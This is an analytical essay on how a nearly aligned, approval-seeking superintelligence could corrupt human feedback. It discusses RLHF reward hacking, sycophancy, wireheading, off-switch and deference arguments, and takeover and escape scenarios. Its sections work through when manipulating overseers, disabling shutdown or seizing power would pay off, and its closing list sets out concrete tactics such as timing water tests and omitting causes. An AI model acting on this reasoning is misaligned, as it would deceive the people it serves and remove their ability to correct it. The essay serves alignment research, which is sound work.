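# How a nearly aligned superintelligence could corrupt human feedback

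## Near misses, approval and feedback channels

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence pursue what people want. Early researchers worried mostly about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or institution at almost every intellectual task, that cared nothing for people and wiped them out while pursuing some other goal. But a superintelligence could also fail if its builders got most things right, so that it kept people alive, listened to them and wanted their approval. Approval is only a proxy for whether people's lives go well, which is harder to measure. A system that wanted approval would have a reason to raise it by any means that worked, including influencing the people who give it. It might leave every vote, rating and off switch in place but manipulate how people use them.

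Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the scenario is hypothetical. A small theoretical literature on AI systems whose goals are almost right is still relevant, as is practical experience with current language models, which developers already train partly on human approval.

### Falling just short

The writer Brian Tomasik calls outcomes of this kind near misses in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He uses the phrase in its dictionary sense, something that "falls just short of success". People who work on accident prevention instead use it for an incident that hurt nobody but easily could have, such as two aircraft passing too close. In Tomasik's sense, the harm does happen, and it can be very large even though the AI's goals were only slightly off.

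A small error in an AI's values could do more damage than a big one. Tomasik compares a nearly aligned AI with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That goal is far from anything humans care about and doesn't particularly involve minds. An AI with goals close to human values might create a great many minds of the kind humans sympathise with, and a mistake in its idea of a good life would then affect all of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* argues that most possible goals ignore suffering, so most failures of training would not produce an AI that tries to increase it. Training that almost succeeds makes suffering an important factor in the AI's decisions, and an error can then lead the AI to increase suffering instead of reducing it.

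Tomasik gives two examples. In the first, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect function V that scores every state of the world by human values, and its builders tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then reverses the sign, so the AI maximises −V and seeks the world that people would rank last. The more precisely the builders captured human values, the worse the result. Tomasik regards this as a toy case and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would correct the cosmic ray's error, and independent teams could check one another's work for a misplaced minus sign, which is a more ordinary mistake.

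Tomasik takes the case seriously because a flip could add far more suffering than a correctly working AI could remove. Suppose the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that opposes suffering can then remove at most that millionth, whereas SignFlip would create all the rest. If the chance of a flip is above one in a million, giving the AI a concern about suffering does more harm than good on average. Both inputs are guesses, and Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and declines to draw an overall verdict from it.

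In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. It tries to, but its notion of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Unlike in SignFlip, the AI's goal isn't reversed and the suffering is a by-product, so Tomasik expects far less of it per mind. The approval-seeking superintelligence resembles MisconfiguredMinds more than SignFlip. Harm isn't its goal, and any harm it does comes from the difference between the goal it pursues and the one its builders intended.

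At worst, a near miss could amount to a suffering risk, or s-risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define this as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Suffering among a small fraction of an enormous population could be enough, and Sotala and Gloor distinguish this from cases where unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, either at one moment or over the whole future. They also discuss near misses under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "flawed realization", in which an AI's goal matches human values in most respects but contains one flaw that drastically changes the outcome. They give the example of Victorian London, where opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth thought the pain a lesser evil than the improper dreams the drugs might cause.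 An AI that learned values from the historical record and gave too much weight to that part of it could preserve a great deal of pain while acting on the values it had learned. A near miss that ruined the lives of one town would be a catastrophe for the town but too small to be an s-risk.

### Whether more alignment research helps

Tomasik argues that near-miss risk peaks somewhere between no alignment research and perfect research. The risk would be about zero with no research, because nobody would have tried to give the AI human values, and zero with perfect research, because the attempt would succeed. He compares this to the Laffer curve, the hump-shaped curve of tax revenue against tax rates. Whether a little more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak the world is on.

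Nobody has quantified either axis, so the argument gives the curve's general shape but not its position. It also covers only near-miss risk. Tomasik points out that a paperclip maximiser might simulate creatures in agony whenever that was useful, since nothing in its goals would stop it, while some near-miss systems might misunderstand sentience so badly that they created very little of it. He has no firm opinion on which kind of AI would cause more suffering in total.

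Sotala and Gloor expect general alignment work to reduce suffering risks, because outcomes full of suffering go against what most humans want. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this work reliably reduces them, partly because of near misses. The disagreement depends on where the peak is and what share of all suffering risk near misses account for, and neither side has estimated either. They agree more on looking for safeguards specifically against near misses. One proposal, which Sotala and Gloor take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is never to give an AI a complete representation of human values, so that a reversed sign would not make it pursue anything worse than death. That would help against SignFlip but do little about an AI that seeks approval, which can go wrong without a reversed sign.

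### Training on approval

Current language models show how approval could become part of an AI's goals. The standard method for training them on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model, which at the start can only continue a text, to follow instructions and answer questions. Next, they show people alternative answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer with a single number. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

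A reward model is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a person will prefer. If the answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The model therefore learns what people choose, and the data contain no separate information about whether they chose well.

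RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and some train models towards a written statement of values. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes training towards a document the company calls a constitution, and mentions paid workers whose tasks include "preference selection". For the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback data as possible training material.

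uses a mixture too: OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the signals that shape its models. So approval is one ingredient among several today, and training on it does not settle what a model ends up pursuing, since "valuing approval" can mean several different things.

Training on human feedback has already produced a real sign flip, on a small scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model learned to write fluent text that would get low ratings. Labellers had been instructed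 to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening it was given. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) deliberately trained two leading open reward models to prefer harmful answers. They trained the models further on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, marking the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. One of the models, built on the language model Llama, had never preferred the harmful answer in their test pairs. After the training, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% to 97% of pairs from seven other fields, depending on which field had supplied the training data. Its overall score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points, from 83.8.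 The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, where it preferred the harmful answer 17% or 37% of the time. Because the researchers mislabelled the data deliberately, the experiment does not show how often such reversals arise by accident, but it does show that a reward model can have its preferences reversed and still score well on a general test.

### Why approval comes out almost right

An AI that pursues approval is a more likely near miss than one whose goal has a reversed sign, because it can arise without anyone making a blunder. The training data contains people's judgements rather than any direct measure of their welfare. In most everyday cases the two agree, since the answers people like are usually better. Training that rewards approval will therefore mostly reward serving people's welfare too, and the difference appears only where people misjudge.

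Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise news articles and online posts, using labellers who compared summaries and were told to penalise inaccuracy. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the posts. Copying kept most summaries accurate (29 of 30 for news and 26 of 30 for posts, as judged by the researchers), but the researchers did not believe the model wrote better summaries than people did. They thought labellers had worked quickly by mainly checking for copying, which is very easy to check, and that the model had learned to satisfy that check.

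A larger case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. This is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the buttons contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Some expert testers had thought the new version's behaviour slightly off, but the company released it because users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

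Both cases illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exam results are a useful measure of learning until teachers start teaching to the exam. Lambert writes that as RLHF training raises the reward model's score, real quality typically rises at first, then levels off and falls while the score keeps climbing. How far it falls depends on the mathematics of the particular measure and target. The model is still getting better at the proxy when this happens, but the proxy differs slightly from what its developers wanted.

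### The links of a feedback channel

A feedback channel is any route by which people's judgements reach and affect an AI, such as a rating, a vote, a complaint or an off switch. An invented example helps to show its parts. A superintelligence runs a settlement of 1,000 people and has 100 units of effort to spend. Every month each resident gives it a rating from 0 to 10, and once a year the residents vote on whether to shut it down. The numbers are arbitrary and prove nothing about real systems, but they make it possible to follow one judgement from start to finish. Take the settlement's drinking water:

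1. The world: the water contains a certain amount of lead.
2. What people observe: they see that it runs clear, and they read whatever test results reach them.
3. What they believe: they conclude that the water is safe, or that it isn't.
4. What they value: they care about their health to some degree, and about comfort, privacy and other things besides.
5. What they report: each resident settles on a number, and later on a vote.
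6. How reports are combined: someone averages the 1,000 ratings and counts the votes.
7. What the AI does in response: it moves some of its 100 units to the waterworks, or shuts down if the vote goes against it.

Information can be lost or distorted at any of these points, as happened in the 2019 experiments. The labellers who rewarded copied sentences could see the articles but checked only part of what mattered, so the error arose between what they could observe and what they came to believe. An earlier version of the same project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the model's changing output. In the settlement, an 8 in the tenth year may likewise mean something different from an 8 in the first. Combining the reports also loses information. If 900 residents give a 9 and 100 give a 0, the average is 8.1, which could also be the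 average if everyone were fairly content.

The labellers recognised the explicit text and rated it accordingly, but the reversed reward at the last step made training move the model in the wrong direction. They had no other channel for stopping the process. Ziegler and colleagues suggest something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line. The settlement's vote also lets people stop the machine, but only once a year and only if enough of them agree that something is wrong.

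An honest improvement enters the channel at the first link. The superintelligence filters out the lead, people notice, and ratings rise. Feedback tampering means influencing people so that their feedback changes even though what they are judging has not improved. It can enter at any link from the second to the fifth, by changing what people see, believe, care about or feel able to say. If ten units spent on filters and ten units spent on reassurance would each raise the average rating from 7 to 8, the ratings alone give the superintelligence no reason to prefer the filters.

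## Whether an AI that values approval would keep the channels

An AI that can raise its ratings by reassuring people might also raise them by seizing the rating system, or by getting rid of the people who give low marks. Whether it would leave votes and off switches in place depends on what exactly it is trying to raise. "Approval" could refer to at least five things:

- the recorded score, meaning the number stored in the computer that collects the ratings
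- the act of approving, such as pressing a button or casting a vote
- the sincere feeling of approval, whether or not anyone expresses it
- the approval that people, as they are now, would give to each action before the AI takes it
- the approval that people would give if they were fully informed

For an AI to want one of these means only that it chooses whichever actions it expects to bring about the most of it.

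The five mostly rise and fall together during training, so an AI trained on approval could end up valuing any of them. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the AI researcher Abram Demski describes an AI that learns to build bridges from examples that people have labelled as bridge-building or not. The AI could learn the intended idea, or it could learn "whatever people labelled as bridge-building", which fits the labels at least as well. More examples can't separate the two ideas, because that would take an example labelled both yes and no. Similarly, "behaviour that earns a high rating" fits every rating in the training data, including the mistaken ones, while "behaviour that is good for people" fits only the correct ones.

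In the settlement of 1,000 residents, the five goals give an AI different reasons to abolish the annual shutdown vote, replace the residents, manipulate them or leave everything alone:

| What the AI wants | Abolish the vote | Replace the people | Manipulate the people | Respect the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded score | Gains | Needs nobody | Gains until it controls the record | Only while people could stop it |
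| Act of approving | Loses | Gains if the newcomers count | Gains if exposure is unlikely | If exposure is likely |
| Feeling of approval | Gains little | Gains if the newcomers count | Gains if exposure is unlikely | If exposure is likely |
| Present approval of each action | Loses | Loses | Loses if people understand the plan | Yes |
| Informed approval | Loses evidence | Loses if the goal names existing people | Loses evidence | Until it has learned enough |

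### The recorded score

An AI that wants the recorded score needs the residents only until it controls the computer that stores their ratings. After that, it can enter a 10 every month, whatever they think. The annual vote is then the only thing that could bring the score down, so the AI gets everything it wants by abolishing the vote. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), an analysis of when an AI gains from weakening human control, gives the example of an AI that wants a high count on a smile counter and can do without the people who were supposed to smile.

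Alignment researchers call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever to stimulate themselves. Demski divides it into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem affects AIs that predict their future reward and act to maximise it, since they gain by tampering with whatever delivers the reward. The bridge-building AI, for example, could play a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Its developers could train it not to, but they would have to think of every such trick in advance, and the AI might keep getting cleverer after they had finished.

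Changing how the AI evaluates its plans solves the easy problem. The AI scores each plan in advance with the scoring system it has now, instead of predicting what that system will report afterwards. If the system scores plans by how satisfied the residents will be, writing a 10 into the computer gets a low score because it satisfies nobody. Demski calls these AIs observation-utility agents. They have no reason to tamper with their own scoring, but if they score plans by human approval, they still have a reason to tamper with the humans. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, and it amounts to feedback tampering.

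Even an AI that wanted only the recorded score might leave the vote alone for a while, because it would depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs. Clark points out that it would lose all of these if it got rid of people. A more capable AI would need people less.

### Acts and feelings of approval

An AI that wants people to perform acts of approval gains nothing by abolishing the vote, because it needs residents who are alive and able to vote in its favour. Such a goal therefore gives some protection to people and their right to vote.

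Wanting people's votes doesn't protect the effect of those votes. The feedback channel includes both the vote and the AI's later response to the result. An AI that wanted only the votes could secretly disconnect the off switch, let the residents keep voting, and try to win them back whenever they voted against it. It would also be satisfied with votes from frightened or bribed people.

Threats are much less useful to an AI that wants people to feel sincere approval. It has no direct interest in ballots either, since people can approve of something without saying so. It has to change what they feel. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align an AI that works on the same principles as the human brain, presents a debate between a pessimist and an optimist in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). The pessimist expects that a superintelligence that wanted humans to admire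 it would brainwash them into adoring fans and then alter their brains so that they could feel far more admiration than any human can now.

The AI might also score higher with a different population, since neither goal necessarily specifies whose approval counts. Suppose again that 900 residents rate it 9 and 100 rate it 0. An AI that wants a high average can raise the average from 8.1 to 9 by persuading or forcing the 100 unhappy residents to leave. An AI that wants a high total gains nothing from their departure, but it does gain from adding newcomers who are easily pleased. For the effort it now spends on 1,000 demanding people, it might be able to maintain 10,000 simple creatures that always rate it 10, which would raise the total from 8,100 to 100,000.

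Byrnes describes an extreme version of this, in which an AI that cares only about how much pleasure others feel might kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. An AI that wanted the feeling of approval, wherever it occurred, would have a similar reason to manufacture approvers. A goal that named the present residents would rule out replacing them, but would not settle how much the AI could change them before they stopped being the same people. It would also need a rule for births and deaths. Byrnes worries that an AI with human-like sympathies might leave people out of its concern, or might include teddy bears and spend resources on their supposed welfare.

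### When manipulation pays

Manipulating people through an open channel can earn an AI more approval than honest service would, but it carries a risk of exposure. Say that honest service earns the settlement's AI an average rating of 7 and manipulation earns it 9.5. If the residents find out, they vote to shut it down and it gets 0. Write *p* for the chance that they find out. On average, manipulation is then worth 9.5 × (1 − *p*), and it beats honest service when

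9.5 × (1 − *p*) > 7, which means *p* < 2.5 / 9.5, or about 26%.

Manipulation is worth more to the AI than honesty when the chance of exposure is 10%, but less when the chance is 40%, because its value falls from 8.55 to 5.7.

The threshold depends on the assumed numbers. If honest service earned a 9, the AI would gain from manipulation only when the chance of exposure was below about 5%, so an AI that can please people honestly has less reason to deceive them. Disconnecting the off switch would have the opposite effect, because if the AI could survive exposure and win back enough trust to average a 4, it would gain from manipulation up to a chance of about 45%. If exposure in any of ten years would leave the AI with nothing, it would gain from manipulation only if the chance of exposure each year was below about 3%, because a yearly risk of 3% adds up to 26% over the decade.

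Clark gives a more general formula for comparing any attempt to weaken human control with simply accepting it. The net gain from the attempt is

*q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d*′ − *d*).

Here *q* is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is what the AI gains if it does, *c* is what the AI loses just by trying, and *p* is the chance of provoking people to intervene. The last bracket is how much worse off that intervention would leave the AI than accepting control. The gain in Clark's model is a lower risk that people will overrule the AI, and in the settlement it is a higher rating, but the arithmetic has the same form. With Δ = 2.5, *c* = 0, a loss of 7 from intervention, and manipulation that works unless someone exposes it, the formula gives the same 26%. The formula also allows for manipulation that fails without anyone noticing. If the attempt works half the time, the AI gains only when the chance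 of exposure is below about 18%.

Nobody can yet measure these quantities for an advanced AI, and Clark doesn't claim to know which strategy would be best. But employees and companies face a similar calculation with the people they answer to, and Clark notes that they almost never try to get rid of those people. Instead, they lobby, withhold information or make themselves too important to replace.

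The calculation depends on the AI's own estimate of the risk. That estimate could be very low, because a superintelligence would be much better at hiding things than the residents would be at finding them. The pessimist in Byrnes's debate makes this point about honesty in general, arguing that as an AI becomes more powerful, it can find lies so unlikely to be exposed that the thought of exposure no longer deters it.

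### Judging each action by present approval

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed a way around the hard problem of wireheading in the 2010s. An approval-directed agent, in his sense, chooses each action by whether its overseer, as they are now, would approve of it. It doesn't make plans to collect as much approval as possible over time. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes follows Demski in treating this as the solution to the easy problem applied a second time. An AI that evaluates plans with its present scoring system has no reason to rewrite that system. Similarly, an AI that evaluates plans by its present overseer's opinion has no reason to brainwash the overseer, who would object to the plan. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is the training method Christiano suggested for building such agents. Byrnes doubts that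 it would work but wants to keep the idea of the agents themselves.)

In the settlement, ratings alone gave the AI no reason to filter lead out of the water rather than reassure people about it. If the residents understood both plans today, they would approve of the filters and reject the reassurance, so an approval-directed AI would install the filters. For the same reason, it would not abolish their vote or replace them with people who are easier to please.

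This only works if the residents are judging the real plan. They might approve the reassurance if the description they were given left out the lead. The phrase "as they are now" also needs a date. If the residents judge each action by the opinions they hold at the time, a series of small changes, each acceptable to them, could change their opinions a great deal, although the AI would have no reason to plan for that. If the developers fix a date instead, the AI will keep serving the opinions the residents held then, which they may since have changed for good reasons.

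Byrnes concedes two difficulties that Demski had already raised. The first is that no human overseer could judge all the plans. A person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and a useful amount of AI work would involve billions or trillions. Many of these would also be in terms no human could follow. The AI would therefore have to consult a learned imitation of the overseer, whose judgments might come to differ from the real overseer's. By Goodhart's law, an AI that searched hard for plans the imitation rated highly would tend to find plans it had overrated.

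The other difficulty is that the overseer's ignorance limits what the AI can do. Byrnes imagines an AI that is trying to invent new nanotechnology and considers exploring an exotic physical effect. The overseer has never heard of the effect, so an accurate imitation of the overseer has no useful opinion about it. Demski describes the limit as one of foresight, because an AI that seeks approval one action at a time may be unable to compete with one that plans ahead. A developer who accepted that limit could fall behind others who did not.

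Byrnes adds his own argument that human pride already works something like this. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it now, which counts against the plan even if Alex is sure it would succeed. Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when they imagine someone they admire approving of them, even if nobody is watching.

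If Byrnes is right about pride, an intelligent mind can work like this at least some of the time, but he doesn't expect ordinary training to produce an AI that works this way. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he considers a developer who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to want to be seen following the rules, but to take no pride in following them. Language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learned from human writing, but researchers disagree about whether that behaviour would last as the models became more powerful.

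Human pride may also depend on some chance of getting caught. The pessimist in Byrnes's debate argues that people need occasional contact with others who could catch and shame them, and that they often start to behave badly when they have unchecked power. The optimist replies that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, he thinks, stayed fairly sane and humble. If the pessimist is right, an AI with human-like pride might manipulate the residents once the chance of exposure was low enough. The optimist's view implies that it might stay honest even when it was certain that no one would discover a lie.

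A reader who commented on Byrnes's essay about approval-directed agents also objected that nothing in the arrangement corrects an imagined overseer's opinions if they drift away from what is good. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the example of human pride can solve the two difficulties he concedes.

### Informed approval and the off switch

An AI that wants to do what people would approve of if they were fully informed has a different reason to leave the channel alone. People's ratings and votes are evidence of what they would approve of, and manipulating people would spoil that evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out the mathematics of this reasoning.

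In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and in the simplest version the human knows whether the action would be good.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The average values are:

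- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by 4 if it leaves the switch working, because the human presses it only when the action would do harm.

The whole gain from waiting comes from what the human knows. If the human always says yes, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting. If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better to ignore the switch. If the human is right with probability *r*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 10*r* − 4. That is more than 2 only if *r* is above 0.6, so in this example the human has to be right more often than the robot's own best guess would be. A robot that was 95% sure its action was good would do better to ignore a human who was right 90% of the time.

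Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a formula for the robot's incentive to wait when its beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. The formula multiplies the variance of those beliefs by how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value, then subtracts the size of the robot's average estimate multiplied by the chance that the human overrules it. The robot therefore has little reason to wait if it is nearly certain of the action's value, or if the human's decision doesn't depend on that value. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

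*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) describes a fine balance in how uncertain the robot should be. A robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants has less reason to defer, while one that is too unsure is inefficient. A superintelligence would probably be confident about many things and would know that people often make mistakes, so the game is less reassuring about it than about a household robot.

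The robot in the game also cannot mislead the human, because it can only ask honestly or not ask. If an AI wanted what was good for the human and could choose how to put the question, it would have no reason to slant it. Steering the human into always saying yes would make the answer uninformative, and the gain of 4 would disappear. But an AI that wanted the yes itself would lose nothing this way, since it would not be asking in order to learn anything. The off-switch game therefore gives no reason to expect honesty from an AI that wants acts or feelings of approval.

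An AI that is still learning its values could fall between these cases. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an AI whose future values depend on the answers it receives. It can predict its programmer's reply before asking "Should I do action A?" If its current values favour A and it expects a no, it has a reason not to ask, or to word the question to get a yes. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski warns that an AI told to maximise human values before it is sure what they are may have perverse incentives to manipulate people. Informed approval protects the channel only if nothing the AI does to people can change what counts as their informed approval.

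### Learning enough to stop deferring

Even an AI that wants informed approval might defer to people only for a time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the robot's only source of information about the action's value is the human's decision. If the robot had other sources, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needed from those sources and then decide for itself.

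*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops this into a general objection. An AI that is unsure what people want has a better option than letting them shut it down, even though they know something it doesn't. It can avoid shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can about what they want, and then pursue that goal itself. After that it has nothing left to learn from them and no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

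The numerical example illustrates the objection if the robot has a second possible action, worth +10 exactly when the first is worth −10. A robot that waits and accepts shutdown still gets 6 on average, because it cannot take the second action once it is off. A robot that disables the switch, works out from people's behaviour which action is good, and takes it gets 10, so it would give up almost 4 to learn the answer this way.

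Scott Alexander tells a comic version in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. The humans argue that it should let them switch it off, since they know their favourite colour and are likely to use a lot of it. The AI asks what the colour is, and when they say red, it kills them all and makes red paperclips. Alexander argues that the same reasoning applies to an AI whose learned goal differs from human values by only 1% or 0.1%.

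Arbital allows some exceptions for small differences. The AI might expect its preferred outcome to be good enough that people wouldn't fight it, so it could leave the off switch alone because it didn't expect anyone to use it. Or it might judge that the difference wasn't worth a fight, in which case it might not resist even if people tried to use the switch.

Alexander's article also records an exchange between Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose side Alexander was presenting. Russell argued that having an AI search for human values is real progress, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. He also maintained that the AI would eventually let people shut it off, for the reasons given in the original paper. Yudkowsky agreed that a procedure for learning human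 values would be simpler than a full description of them, but denied that it would help with shutdown. He argued that an AI with an imperfect procedure would still do better to extract the information from people and then act on its own.

The objection matters less if the AI would eventually learn exactly what informed people would approve of, because its refusal to defer might then do no harm. But if what it learned was slightly different, people would need the switch most once the AI no longer saw any use for it. Until then, the AI would have some reason to keep people's answers honest, since it would still be learning from them.

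### Caring about people without deferring to them

Clark reaches a similar result for an AI that has nothing left to learn. Its goal is human welfare, and it doesn't expect human correction to improve that goal or its work. Killing people would defeat the goal, but the AI could still make them less likely to use the off switch. If that left them no worse off by its measure of welfare, its goal would give it no reason to refrain.

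Clark separates two ways people might become less inclined to intervene. In the settlement, the residents might stop voting for shutdown because they can see that the water has improved, which Clark calls trust. They might also stop because the AI has distorted their information or made it harder for them to organise, which Clark calls capture. An AI that cares only about welfare has no reason in its goal to prefer trust to capture unless that goal includes people's informed control.

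Clark argues that a welfare goal would do little to stop an AI from manipulating the people who can switch it off, even though most people would count manipulation as a harm to them, because there are so few of them. He roughly estimates that the leading laboratories and their regulators employ about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people, or 0.00025%. If the AI adds up everyone's welfare, manipulating all 20,000 lowers the total by at most that share, even if it destroys everything good in their lives. Concern for their welfare would deter the AI only if it had even less than that to gain.

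The share is larger when more of the people affected have a say. In Clark's example, a district of 10,000 people has 200 local overseers, so the share is 2%. All 1,000 residents of the settlement can vote, so an AI would have to manipulate hundreds of them to control the result, and the harm would be a large part of everything it cared about. If only a committee of five could vote, the share would be 0.5%.

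These figures assume that manipulation harms only the overseers, and that the most the AI could achieve is worth about as much as the whole population's present welfare. Clark names other theories of welfare on which everyone is worse off under a power that answers to nobody. On those theories, manipulation harms the whole population, and that harm can be enough to deter the AI. An AI that expected people to catch its mistakes would also have a reason to keep their control intact, as in the off-switch game. An AI that people already trusted would gain little from manipulating them, since they would rarely overrule it.

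### Whether it would seize power anyway

An AI that wanted approval might leave the voting system alone only until it could safely take control of it. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes an argument of this kind about fitness-seeking AIs, whose main aim is to do well in training and evaluation. It describes several types. A reward-seeking AI wants a high reward for its current task. Others want developers to reinforce each of their actions, or to keep deploying them.

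Redwood Research thinks AIs that value approval are safer in some ways than ones with ambitious long-term plans. Many would be easy to satisfy. Each copy would want reward for itself and might report another copy to get it. They would also probably misbehave early enough for developers to notice, because they would want reward now. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that if an AI wanted a grader to give its behaviour a high score, developers could provide that score without changing the model they deploy.

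Redwood Research nevertheless expects that a sufficiently capable fitness-seeker would be at high risk of taking over. People can easily give it a high score, but they can also stop. They are unpredictable, particularly while powerful AI is disrupting the balance of power, and they may build stronger systems and lose interest in keeping the older one satisfied. At some point, the AI could secure its reward more reliably by force than by cooperating.

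The size of that risk depends on how likely a takeover is to work. If the settlement's residents promise the AI a permanent 10, and it thinks there is a 5% chance they will break the promise and leave it with 0, the promise is worth 9.5 on average. A takeover that yields 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails is worth more only if its chance of success is above 95%. Even if all it wants is a high number, a superintelligence might be confident enough of success to break a bargain that a weaker AI would keep.

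This argument works best for an AI that wants the recorded score. One that wanted acts or feelings of approval would also benefit from power over people, but would have to be careful how it took that power. Residents who watched it seize the police and the electricity supply would probably stop sincerely approving of it, and votes cast out of fear would satisfy only an AI that didn't care why people voted for it. An AI that wanted sincere approval would have a reason to take control quietly and keep holding elections. An approval-directed agent would reject a takeover that people would object to now, if its imitation of them was accurate.

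How far ahead the AI looks also matters. Redwood Research notes that an AI that cares only about its reward for a short task has little time to overthrow anyone, whereas one working on a large project has more opportunity. Byrnes similarly contrasts two AIs that give advice. The first wants people to be pleased soon after it answers, so it will try to be convincing whether or not the answer is correct, but the second wants them to be pleased in the long run, which gives it a reason to take over the world and brainwash them.

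Redwood Research also doubts that these goals would stay the same. One copy of an AI might adopt a more ambitious aim during a difficult task and pass it on to others through shared memory or messages. Developers who train away the misbehaviour they can see may be left with AIs that hide it better. If satisfying an AI takes few resources, an outsider can bribe it to work against its developers. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative and is unsure whether an AI capable of taking over would still be a fitness-seeker.

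An AI could also escape human control without attacking anyone or changing anyone's mind, by acquiring its own power supply and hardware or by placing copies of itself where the off switch would not affect them. Clark calls this bypass and considers it the most likely danger from an AI with a welfare goal, because it harms nobody directly and is quieter than a takeover. The threat of a harsh response would do little to discourage it, since the switch would not work on an AI that had already escaped. People would have to detect the escape while it was under way, or rely on the cost of independent hardware to deter the AI.

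## How a channel that stays open can be manipulated

An AI that keeps the ratings and the vote, because it wants people to go on approving of it, can still influence the result at every link between the world and its own response. In the settlement of 1,000 residents, each link gives it a different opportunity:

1. The world: the AI can improve what people rate and neglect the rest. If residents judge their water by taste and pressure, it can spend all its effort on those and none on lead, which they can't taste.
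2. What people observe: it can choose when to test. Running a tap for ten minutes flushes out lead that collected in the pipe overnight, so a sample taken afterwards gives an accurate but reassuring figure.
3. What they believe: children's headaches could come from lead or from a virus, and the AI can mention only the virus.
4. What they value: years of stories praising people who bear hardship cheerfully could lead residents to care less about their health. They would then rate the water higher while knowing exactly what was in it.
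5. What they report: if the rating form demands a written explanation for any score below 5, some residents who think the water deserves a 3 will enter a 5.
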